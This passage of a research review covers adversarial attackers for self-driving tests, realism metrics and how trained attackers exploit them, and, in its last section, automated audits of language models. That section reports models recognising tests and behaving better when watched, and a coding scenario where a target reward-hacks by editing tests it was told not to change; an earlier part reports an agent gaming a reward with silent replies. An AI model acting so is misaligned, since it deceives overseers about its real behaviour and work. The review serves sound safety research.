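Nie and colleagues say that the dial covers the whole Pareto front. Their proof assumes that both rewards are concave near the experts, so the front has no dents there. If that assumption holds, a weighted sum could reach the same trade-offs with enough retraining. Blending avoids the retraining, but the proof gives no reason to think that blending would find an attacker like the awkward merger.

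### SAGE's results

The main test uses about 370 scenes from Waymo's recordings. The target replays its recorded path, so it cannot react to the attacker. CAT, the baseline that shows odd behaviour most often, picks the predicted path most likely to hit the target, while the rule-based attacker bends its path towards the target's. The shares in the last column are derived from the published map penalty, which seems to increase by 50 points for each scene with a solid-line crossing.

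| Attacker | Scenes with a collision | Behaviour penalty | Scenes with a line crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0 | 16% | 0.33 | 2% |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0.5 | 50% | 0.48 | 2% |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 1 | 76% | 1.43 | 2% |
| KING | 41% | 5.88 | 12% |
| CAT | 95% | 8.94 | 18% |
| Rule-based attacker | 100% | 2.80 | 15% |

At its most aggressive, SAGE caused about four fifths as many collisions as CAT with less than a sixth of the behaviour penalty. The comparison favours SAGE somewhat, because Nie and colleagues trained it on the same penalty and scenes they used in the test.

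It is also unclear why SAGE's behaviour penalty is low. Removing the realism penalty from training raised it only to 1.97, still far below CAT's. SAGE takes the most probable paths directly from the prediction network and skips a standard step that spreads the candidates out. CAT probably keeps that step, so it may have stranger paths to choose from.

SAGE did worse than CAT on another measure, with speeds further from those in the recordings. Nie and colleagues suggest this is because SAGE finds coherent but rare behaviour. That doesn't explain why the gap was largest at an adversarial weight of 0, where the driving should be the most ordinary.

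The attacks worked much less well on targets that could react:

| Target | SAGE, weight 0 | SAGE, weight 0.5 | SAGE, weight 1 | CAT | Rule-based attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded path | 16% | 50% | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Simple car-following model | 14% | 21% | 34% | 43% | 61% |
| Driver trained by reinforcement learning | 11% | 14% | 28% | 30% | 66% |
| Rule-based expert that predicts collisions | 5% | 11% | 20% | 18% | 24% |

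SAGE chooses the whole attacking path in advance, based on how the target drove in the undisturbed scene, so it may miss a target that slows down. The dial also loses much of its effect. Against the driver trained by reinforcement learning, moving it from 0 to 0.5 added only nine collisions in 366 scenes. However, SAGE gave up less disruption for its realism here. CAT's lead over SAGE shrank from 19 percentage points to 2 against this driver, and disappeared against the rule-based expert.

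Nie and colleagues also tested whether strict priority for the map was necessary. Their penalties for hitting objects and crossing lines convert into the following counts out of 369 scenes:

| Treatment of the map | Collisions with the target | Hit another object | Crossed a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map rule | 245 | 142 | 86 |
| Weighted penalty | 288 | 43 | 11 |
| Strict priority | 281 | 27 | 8 |

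Some form of map rule clearly matters, but the counts only modestly support the paper's claim that separating hard constraints from preferences is critical. Strict priority prevented 16 more collisions with other objects than the weighted penalty did, and 3 more line crossings. The weighted penalty caused slightly more collisions with the target.

SAGE broke the map rule in up to 35 scenes, or about 9%, even though it gives the rule strict priority when ranking paths for training. The trained network can still propose an invalid path, and the formula that picks the final path at test time has no term for the map. Checking the candidates at test time and discarding the invalid ones would make the rule a hard threshold.

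### Training a driver against SAGE

Nie and colleagues then trained new drivers against each attacker, using 300 scenes for training and 70 for testing. SAGE's attacks became more aggressive as training went on. The first four columns give collision rates under different test conditions, and the last gives the average share of the route completed in normal traffic.

| Driver trained against | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks | Normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
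|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rule-based attacker | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| CAT | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| SAGE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Each driver did best against the attacker it had trained with, but the one trained on SAGE came a close second in the other two adversarial tests. It also completed more of its route than any other driver in all four conditions. The driver trained on rule-based attacks had fewer collisions in normal traffic, partly, it seems, because it had learned to drive about a third slower than the driver trained on SAGE.

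These results support the view that plausible attacks make better training data, although some of the differences amount to one or two scenes out of 70. The gradual increase in aggression may also explain part of the difference, since SAGE has a dial that makes it easy to start gently and CAT does not.

### ExamPPO's confrontation factor

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, built a dial into a single attacker, ExamPPO, that responds to the target as it drives. The reward is

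$$r = \sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}} + \omega_p\,r_{\text{penalty}} + \omega_c\,r_{\text{collision}}$$

where α runs from 0 to π/2. The attacker receives α as an input, so one network learns to drive at every level of hostility. It can only slow down, cruise or speed up. The adversarial reward pays it for staying near the target, making the target slow down, braking hard close by and blocking the way. The efficiency reward pays it for keeping up its own speed, much like the personal reward in Wachi's attackers. The penalty applies when it leaves the road.

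This is a weighted sum whose relative weights vary with α, but the collision term changes sign abruptly. The attacker loses a point for a collision up to α = 3π/20 and gains a point above that. The sine and cosine also add up to 1 at either end of α's range but to 1.41 in the middle, so the fixed penalty for leaving the road counts for relatively less at middle settings.

Guo and colleagues tested five settings at an intersection without traffic lights, against three different drivers. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision:

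| α as a share of π/2 | Collision reward | Rule-based driver | Learned driver | Learned driver with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | +1 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 0.7 | +1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.9 | +1 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Most of the change in the results occurs between 0.5 and 0.7, so the control looks more like a switch than the smooth, continuous control the paper describes. A tester who wanted an attacker that succeeds in about 60% of episodes might have trouble finding the right setting. A dent in the Pareto front would be expected to cause this difficulty, though the jump in the collision reward could also contribute.

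The gentle settings are useful as a baseline. Guo and colleagues rate the driver with memory as the most robust of the three, but it crashed in 30% of episodes even when the attacker lost a point for every collision. Its results changed little across the first three settings, perhaps only because it drove badly in all of them.

In Guo and colleagues' examples from the most hostile settings, the attacker enters the intersection, almost stops in the target's lane and waits to be hit. They count a collision as the target's failure if the attacker got there first and the target didn't yield, a test based on the right-of-way rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The target was at fault by that test in at least 96% of episodes at the two highest settings. They say the attacker isn't meant to show unrealistic aggression, but they don't score the realism of its driving at any setting, so a tester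 can't tell how hostile the attacker can be made before it stops driving like a person.

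## Realism scores computed from data, and how attackers exploit them

Many studies score how realistic an attack is, usually by comparing it with recorded driving. The score may be a count of broken rules, the distance between the attack's speeds and recorded speeds, or the attack's probability under a traffic model. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If engineers reward an attacker for scoring well, training will favour any unrealistic attack that scores well.

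### Physical and map checks

The simplest scores count violations. Rahmani and colleagues list the standard ones: how often a vehicle leaves the drivable area, how often two vehicles overlap, and whether speed, acceleration and curvature stay within a real vehicle's limits. Failing a check is strong evidence of unrealistic driving, since no real car jumps three metres sideways. But a driver can pass every check while braking hard in front of the target every ten seconds for no reason, so passing is weak evidence of realism.

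Some realism checks need adapting for attacks. An overlap between two vehicles normally means a simulation has gone wrong, but an attacker may be trying to cause a collision. *AnchorDrive* (2026) therefore counts collisions with the target as success and collisions with other vehicles as unrealistic. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not penalise attackers for leaving the road, because drivers in real crashes often leave it.

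### Distances between distributions

Researchers often pool the speeds or accelerations of all the simulated vehicles and compare them with the recorded ones. A common measure is the first-order Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other. For two sets of the same size, we sort each from smallest to largest, pair them off and average the gaps:

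$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

Suppose that four recorded cars drive at steady speeds of 10, 12, 14 and 16 metres per second, and compare two simulated sets:

| Simulated cars | Does each car drive normally? | Distance in speed |
|---|---|---|
| All four hold a steady 14 m/s | Yes | 2 m/s |
| Each drives at 10, 16, 12 and 14 m/s in successive seconds | No | 0 |

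Every trajectory in the first set looks normal, but the set has too little variety. The second set matches the real pooled speeds exactly, but none of its trajectories resemble how people drive. Comparing pooled accelerations as well would show that the second set is unrealistic. But pooled accelerations don't include when or why a car braked, so braking at a green light counts the same as braking at a red one.

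Averaging also hides rare extremes. If one acceleration in a thousand is an impossible 30 m/s² instead of 0, the distance rises by only 0.03. *AnchorDrive* pools the attacker's speeds with the target's, which dilutes the attacker's behaviour further. If the target drives just as the recorded cars did, pooling at least halves any distance the attacker causes. *CCFM* (2026) combines off-road driving with distances in acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) into one realism score. It compares the motion of the vehicles that react to the attack, so a good score is weak evidence that the attacker drives realistically.

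Distances can also conflict with other measures of realism. *Adv-BMT* (2025) compares histograms of speed and acceleration using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. By this measure, the three earlier attackers it tests, including CAT, are slightly more realistic than its own attacker. But in the tests of SAGE, CAT had by far the highest penalty for odd behaviour, while SAGE had low penalties but speeds further from the recordings.

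### Likelihood under a traffic model

Unlike pooled speeds, a traffic model can assign a probability to a whole trajectory in its surroundings. *Learning from Risk* (2025) generates trajectories from a short list of hidden numbers. Its realism score is a weighted average that includes the log-likelihood of those numbers, their distance from the original scene's, and the smoothness of the path. High smoothness can therefore offset low likelihood. Likelihood also has the weakness described earlier for adaptive stress testing, since the most probable driving may be blander than anyone's real driving.

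### The Waymo score

The best-known realism score comes from a public competition for traffic simulators. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. In the 2025 version, described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible eight-second continuations. For each of ten measures, the scoring program builds a histogram of the simulated values and finds the probability, or likelihood, it assigns to the recorded value. For example, if a car's simulated speed falls in the same range as its recorded speed in 8 of the 32 continuations, the likelihood is 0.25.

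The final score is a weighted average of the ten likelihoods. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the weights:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a vehicle or person collides with another | 0.25 |
| Whether it leaves the drivable area | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest other road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
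| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration | 0.05 each |

Waymo added the red-light measure in 2025. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open.

The score measures how probable the real future is in the simulator, not how probable the simulated futures are in reality. It therefore penalises a simulator heavily for missing what people did, but only lightly for adding a few absurd futures. If a car rams another in one of 32 simulated continuations, the likelihood of the recorded, collision-free outcome falls from 1 to 31/32, which lowers the score by less than 0.008 points through the collision measure.

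By contrast, an attacker that succeeds every time can score poorly even if the rest of its driving is realistic. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested an earlier, nine-measure version of the score on scenes with no recorded collisions. Copies of the recorded driving scored 0.82 and a random driver scored 0.454. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies, and changing nothing else, lowered their score to 0.57, which is closer to the random driver's score than to their original score.

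Even exact copies don't score 1, because the score ignores timing. Waymo describes a histogram at each step, but Cornelisse reports that the published code pools all the steps of a drive into one. If a recorded car spends equal time in four speed ranges, a perfect copy gives each recorded speed a likelihood of only 0.25. Pooling also means a car that waits and then drives through a junction gets the same speed score as one that drives through and then waits.

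Errors in the recordings also affect the scores. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. Waymo's cars recorded ordinary driving, so nearly all of the collisions are probably labelling errors. A copy of the recorded driving with every such event removed scored 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard, although the exact rank means little because the leaderboard uses different scenes. Based on the score's weights, these events alone should lower a flawless driver's score by about 0.05, over ten times the 0.0044 that separates the eight leading simulators in Pei and colleagues' comparison.

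### Should attacks match everyday driving?

A good set of attacks cannot match everyday traffic, because everyday traffic contains hardly any failures. The most faithful set possible would be a random sample of the failures that really happen. Its KL divergence from ordinary traffic has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid \text{failure})\,\|\,p(x)\big) = \log\frac{1}{P(\text{failure})}$$

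This holds because every failure is 1/P(failure) times as common in the sample as on the road, and the sample contains no other episodes. In Feng and colleagues' simulated highway traffic, about one episode in 6.3 million ended in a crash, so even a perfect sample of crashes would have a divergence of 15.7 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and each nat represents a factor of about 2.7.) No attacker that crashes in every episode can have a smaller divergence. A tester should therefore compare attacks with real failures, or at least allow for this minimum divergence.

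*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) makes that comparison using about 500 recordings of real dangerous driving, and keeps about 100 of them out of training for the evaluation. It also warns against treating a low collision rate as a sign of realism, because a generator can get one by producing only ordinary scenes.

Stoler and colleagues' method, RCG, learns what dangerous driving looks like. A neural network converts each trajectory, together with the surrounding traffic, into a list of 16 numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of trajectories in the same class (safe, neutral or unsafe) near each other. The class depends on whether the driver's actions made the situation more dangerous than simply carrying on would have. Stoler and colleagues then adjusted the network using 144 crashes from surveillance videos.

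To choose an attack, RCG takes 32 candidate paths from a traffic model, keeps the 6 that come closest to the target, and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to known unsafe examples. Those examples come from the large dataset of ordinary driving, so RCG doesn't compare attacks directly with the filmed crashes, though the crashes do affect how it measures similarity.

Stoler and colleagues added RCG to CAT and to another attacker, SEAL. They also tested a third attacker, GOOSE. The distances in the table measure how much the attacking vehicles differ from recorded ones. The last column gives the success of drivers trained against each attacker, averaged over seven test conditions.

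| Attacker | Target's success under attack | Distance in heading | Distance in acceleration | Success of drivers trained on the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.138 | 0.617 | 31.2% |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.136 | 0.291 | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.135 | 0.281 | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.135 | 0.160 | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.135 | 0.117 | 42.8% |

The five attackers' acceleration scores differ by up to a factor of five, but a tester who measured only heading would find them about equally realistic and hardly different from unmodified traffic, which scored 0.134 on heading.

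RCG made the attacks weaker but more useful for training. The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is relative and amounts to 3 or 4 percentage points. The gain in any single test condition is uncertain, because there were only four training runs per attacker and results varied widely between runs. The crash videos seem to help, since without them SEAL with RCG produced drivers that succeeded 38.4% of the time, less than SEAL alone. Still, the embedding separates the three classes poorly. A simple classifier using it was right 46.8% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

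### Probability, typicality and trained critics

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, asks why a formula for realism is so hard to write, even though computers now generate very realistic images. Theis calls something realistic if it could plausibly have come from a given distribution P, such as the distribution of photographs. Its probability under P is not enough to decide this, as the earlier example of the coin that always lands heads showed.

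Requiring a typical probability, like that of the sequences with 60 heads, doesn't always rule out suspicious sequences. With a fair coin, every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, so by this measure ten heads in a row is as typical as a jumbled sequence. Testing for every suspicious pattern doesn't help either, because each sequence is itself a pattern, and a tester with enough tests would reject everything.

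Another approach is to train a critic, also called a discriminator, to tell real examples from generated ones. As with the classifiers used in imitation learning, engineers have to retrain it whenever the generator changes, and training the two against each other is often unstable. The critic also needs many examples from the generator, but a tester may have only one attack to judge.

Theis's proposed ideal, the universal critic, does not depend on the generator:

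$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A high U means x has a much simpler explanation than P. For example, a fair coin gives every sequence of 1,000 tosses a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term is always 1,000 bits. A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 100 bits, which gives a U of 900. A random-looking sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is near zero. Similarly, a pedestrian who turns towards the car at every step is suspicious, because that short rule explains the path far better than a model of ordinary walking does.

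No program can compute K in general. Theis cites researchers who detected unusual images much better after replacing K with the size of a compressed image file. It is an open question whether such an approximation would still work against a program trained to beat it.

A universal critic can also judge a batch of examples together. If the generator takes C nats to describe, and its KL divergence from P is D, the critic's average score per example in a batch of B is between D − C/B and D. With D = 5 and C = 100, the lower limit is −95 for a single example, which guarantees nothing, and 3 for a batch of 50. So a tester may need many attacks to notice that an attacker is unrealistic, even if each attack would pass on its own. An extreme case is a generator that always returns the same real photograph, since the repetition shows only in a batch.

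*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies this idea to data compression and shows that a compressor can satisfy every computable critic with almost no loss of performance, essentially because it chooses its outputs from random samples of the real distribution. An attacker that selects failures from random samples of traffic cannot avoid the distance of log(1/P(failure)), but it adds no other distortion.

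### Training against a score

Theis points out that a score used in training is much harder to get right than one used only for detection, because it must be correct for any example that training might reach. Suppose a score wrongly passes one absurd attack in 10,000. A tester who uses it to grade 100 absurd attacks from elsewhere will probably miss the error. An attacker that tries a million will find about 100 that pass, and if they also defeat the target, training will make them more common. The hate-speech classifier that an attacker exploited earlier failed in the same way.

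A high score is therefore poor evidence of realism if the attacker trained on that score, since it may come from realistic behaviour or from errors in the score.

Pei and colleagues trained a traffic simulator, SMART-R1, to maximise the Waymo score, and it then took first place on the Waymo leaderboard with 0.7858. They also reported a measure that they did not reward, the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest simulated one. These results come from a small set of validation scenes:

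| Training after the basic model | Waymo score (higher is better) | Displacement error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.4335 |
| Imitation of recordings | 0.7734 | 1.3982 |
| Imitation, then reward | 0.7740 | 1.4216 |
| Imitation, reward, imitation | 0.7746 | 1.4194 |
| Imitation twice, no reward | 0.7730 | 1.4188 |

When Pei and colleagues added the reward, the score rose slightly and displacement error got worse, as we would expect if the simulator had begun to exploit the score. But the changes are tiny, and a second round of imitation without any reward increased the error by about as much. SMART-R1 also had the lowest displacement error of the eight simulators compared on the leaderboard. These results show little sign of serious exploitation, perhaps partly because a KL penalty kept the simulator close to its starting point.

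### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can protect against errors in a reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is what the designer wants and X is the error. For an attacker, V might be the true value of an attack to a tester, and X the mistakes of the classifiers that score it.

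A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally does something with an enormous reward.

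To see how this works, raise the probability of exceeding t to 10/t and calculate the cost:

| Tail of the error | Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, 1/t² | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Heavy, 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Light, e⁻ᵗ | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
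| Light, e⁻ᵗ | 1,000,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can make the same gain with almost no realism penalty by moving to rarer and more extreme errors. This shift doesn't reduce the penalty when errors are light-tailed. If V is light-tailed, a policy that gets its reward from heavy-tailed errors can end up no better than the reference model by the designer's standard.

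Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. This can fail when V and X are not independent. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error X has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher U then selects mediocre examples with large errors, and the average V returns to zero. Realism scores are probably least accurate for strange attacks, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of an attack's real value.

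Two publicly available reward models for chatbots looked light-tailed in most of Kwa and colleagues' tests. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward input 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A stronger search might find more exploitable inputs.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem. Most attackers' rewards are bounded, since toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and a collision usually earns a fixed number of points. Designers can still create a heavy tail by accident. Kuutti and colleagues' reward for short time gaps would probably have a heavy tail if it were not capped. If all very small gaps are about equally likely, the probability that the uncapped reward exceeds t falls only as 1/t.

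With rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier formula also means that the best attacker uses no attack more than e^(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. But this limit depends on how often the reference model would use the attack, not how often a real person would.

### KL penalties and imperfect imitation

Cohen and colleagues show how much the difference between people and a model of them can matter. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the training data can't rule it out. An attacker that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from people.

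Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter ones more weight. For any explanation that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first purple traffic light, and then predicts behaviour that maximises the agent's reward. The data can't distinguish the two. If the second explanation is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, an agent can follow the second explanation with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

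The limit on this penalty doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run. It also shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, and training may not find it.

To see whether real systems behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. A classifier scored the student's replies, and more positive replies earned a higher reward. The student and the reference model were both Mixtral, a publicly available language model. The agent's KL divergence from the reference model had a fixed limit in each conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. Most of the divergence came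 from the first few silences. After that, the reference model assigned a higher probability to silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. That allowance corresponds to behaviour about 22,000 times rarer than normal, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. These results come from six trained agents in one small task, so they make the theory plausible but don't confirm it.

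The same thing could easily happen in driving. Stopping for no reason in the target's lane is improbable, but a model of human driving will have learned that stationary cars mostly stay stationary, so once the attacker has stopped, each further second barely lowers its realism score.

Tightening the penalty may not solve this. In Feng and colleagues' traffic, an attacker that always crashed would need at least 15.7 nats, and 10 were enough to spoil the teacher. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but a limit loose enough to allow crashes may also allow nonsense.

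### Ensembles, held-out scores and limited search

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any model that remains credible given the data. If the true model of human behaviour is among those models, a KL limit measured against the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured against people. The imitator's action probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that it requests help from a person.

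This imitator is also impossible to compute, but an ensemble of ordinary models could approximate it. If three traffic models give a lunge towards the target probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, the lunge has a log-probability of −5.7 under their average and −13.8 under the lowest, which is a much stronger deterrent. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models may all miss the same possibility. This matters less in a simulator, where a mistake wastes an engineer's time. But models trained on recordings without crashes may still all be wrong about crashes.

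An easier safeguard is to evaluate attacks with a score that wasn't used in training, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did when they used GPT-4.1 as a second judge. Similar checks in driving include the roughly 100 held-out recordings in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* and the performance of drivers trained on RCG's attacks. Waymo withholds the recorded futures of its test scenes and allows only three submissions every 30 days. This makes it harder to fit a simulator to those scenes, but anyone can still train on the published scoring formula, as Pei and colleagues did.

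A second score helps more when its errors are independent of the first's. If two scores each wrongly pass 5% of absurd attacks, and their errors are independent, 0.25% will pass both. If the scores come from similar models trained on the same recordings, most attacks that fool the first may also fool the second.

Engineers can also limit how hard the attacker searches. If it draws 32 independent candidates from a traffic model and keeps one, no behaviour can become more than 32 times as common as it was in the model, however wrong the score is. A one-in-a-million manoeuvre appears in at most 32 attacks per million. RCG's choice among 32 paths is limited in roughly this way, although its traffic model may not draw them independently. But failures also become at most 32 times as common, so this works only if the traffic model already produces some.

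## Realism judged by people and by language models

A person watching a driving scene can notice that a driver had no reason to brake, which a comparison of pooled speeds would not show. Several research groups have therefore shown people videos of simulated attacks and asked them to rate the realism, usually from 1 to 5.

### Ratings from drivers and engineers

Realism ratings tend to be high, but they are hard to interpret unless the same people also rate real driving. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes ScenGE, which plans an attack with a language model and then moves nearby cars to block the target's view or its way out. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of these attacks and gave them an average of 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger. All the videos came from ScenGE, so we don't know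 how the drivers would have rated recordings of ordinary driving.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, had people compare learned behaviour with real behaviour. Their simulated drivers and pedestrians learn to avoid each other rather than attack, but the same test would work for attackers. The researchers made three videos of each of four near-collisions at intersections. One replayed the real movements, one used the learned behaviour, and one used the built-in behaviour of the CARLA simulator. All the videos had the same bird's-eye graphics, so raters could compare only the movement. Fifty-one people with a background in transport took part, and the researchers dropped seven whose answers looked careless or biased.

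The real and learned videos both had an average rating of about 4, differing by 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.16), while CARLA's own behaviour scored about 1.6 points lower. Pu and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish the learned behaviour from the real thing. The test doesn't show this, because nobody had to say which videos were real. Two sets of videos can get the same average rating and still be easy to tell apart, for instance if everyone in one set moves a little too smoothly.

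The best-rated real video scored 4.37, lower than the average score for ScenGE's attacks. An attack can't be more realistic than real video, so the difference must come from the raters, the question or the presentation. Ratings from separate studies are therefore not comparable.

Raters agree with each other to some extent. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, had 30 drivers rate 12 videos from their tests of self-driving software. Agreement was 0.714 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every video had a median rating above neutral, though one had a mean below it. Drivers had to explain low ratings. One did not believe that two nearby cars would collide while changing lanes at the same time, and another complained that the cars "were constantly changing lanes".

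People judging realism also react to things unrelated to the attacker's behaviour. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), the largest category of participants' comments on realism concerned objects in the simulated world, such as the design of the car. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that a skid looked unrealistic to raters because the simulator drew the water on the road badly. It also reports that experienced drivers expected road users to react to each other more than the simulated ones did. In *SafeMVDrive* (2025), a questionnaire asked 22 people which driving video in each pair was more realistic, but the paper describes the question as one about visual quality. A designer who wants to know whether an attacker drives like a person needs to ask about its driving separately from visual quality.

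Raters who know that every clip contains an attack will also expect a crash. *SafeGen* (2026) reduces this problem by hiding 10 attacks among 40 ordinary driving segments in a wraparound simulator. The paper reports that the attacks surprised the drivers, but this doesn't show that the attacks were realistic, because an impossible attack would surprise them too.

Other tests let the judge take part. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used two linked driving simulators to stage an encounter at an intersection. One person drove straight ahead while either another person or a program turned left across their path. The first driver then guessed whether the other driver was a person or a program and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper describes the program as close to human. An earlier test on real roads, *Towards human-compatible autonomous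 car* (2022), asked passengers whether a person or an AI had been driving, and the AI did not pass. Neither program was an attacker, but the linked simulators would work well for testing one, because the judge can change how they drive and see whether the other car responds as a person would.

### Audits of language models

Researchers have studied realism judgements most closely in automated audits of language models. In an audit, an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. A judge model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Many of these audits use Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025. Its auditor works from a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario and the behaviour to look for.

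Most of these auditors follow a prompt and were not trained with a reward for the task, so they don't drift towards absurd attacks as learned attackers do. But they also have to provoke a failure while staying believable, and measuring their realism poses the same problem.

An audit has to seem realistic to the target model as well as to the engineer, because the model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in real use. This problem is known as evaluation awareness, and it would make a low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence of how the model behaves after release.

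Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. If an action looks implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to be rewritten. Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, from cues in the task, such as giving the target unusual authority. The classifier is meant to remove only environmental cues, because removing task cues may leave nothing to test, but the boundary between the two is not always clear in practice.

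Anthropic also rewrote many of the seed instructions by hand, adding details such as names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the new instructions alone lowered the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7% in relative terms, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. Independent effects would have combined to about 51%, so the two changes seem to overlap only a little.

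This measure counts only cases where the target's output expresses suspicion of a test. Anthropic also used it to guide the rewriting, so the result may overstate the gain in realism.

Most targets misbehaved about as much as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the new scenarios presented the temptation later and surrounded it with routine material, so some targets missed it. Measured misbehaviour can therefore fall because the audit has become a weaker test.

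### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism by comparing audits with real use. They show a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with N real transcripts and calculate

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge ranks the audit above real transcript } i\big]$$

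W is the realism win rate. A judge that could only guess would give an average of 50%.

Kissane and colleagues criticized two older measures of realism. Counting the targets that voice a suspicion of being tested misses any that suspect it but stay silent. A judge's ratings of single transcripts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how well calibrated the judge is. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate transcripts this way, its ratings clustered around a few values, and it confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

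Their main experiment used five scenarios in which the target has to fix a bug. One of the program's automated tests is impossible to pass, and the user asks the target not to change the tests. A target that changes them anyway is reward hacking, meaning that it appears to succeed without doing the task. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). They ran 50 audits with the library and 50 without, and compared each set with 25 of the first author's own coding sessions.

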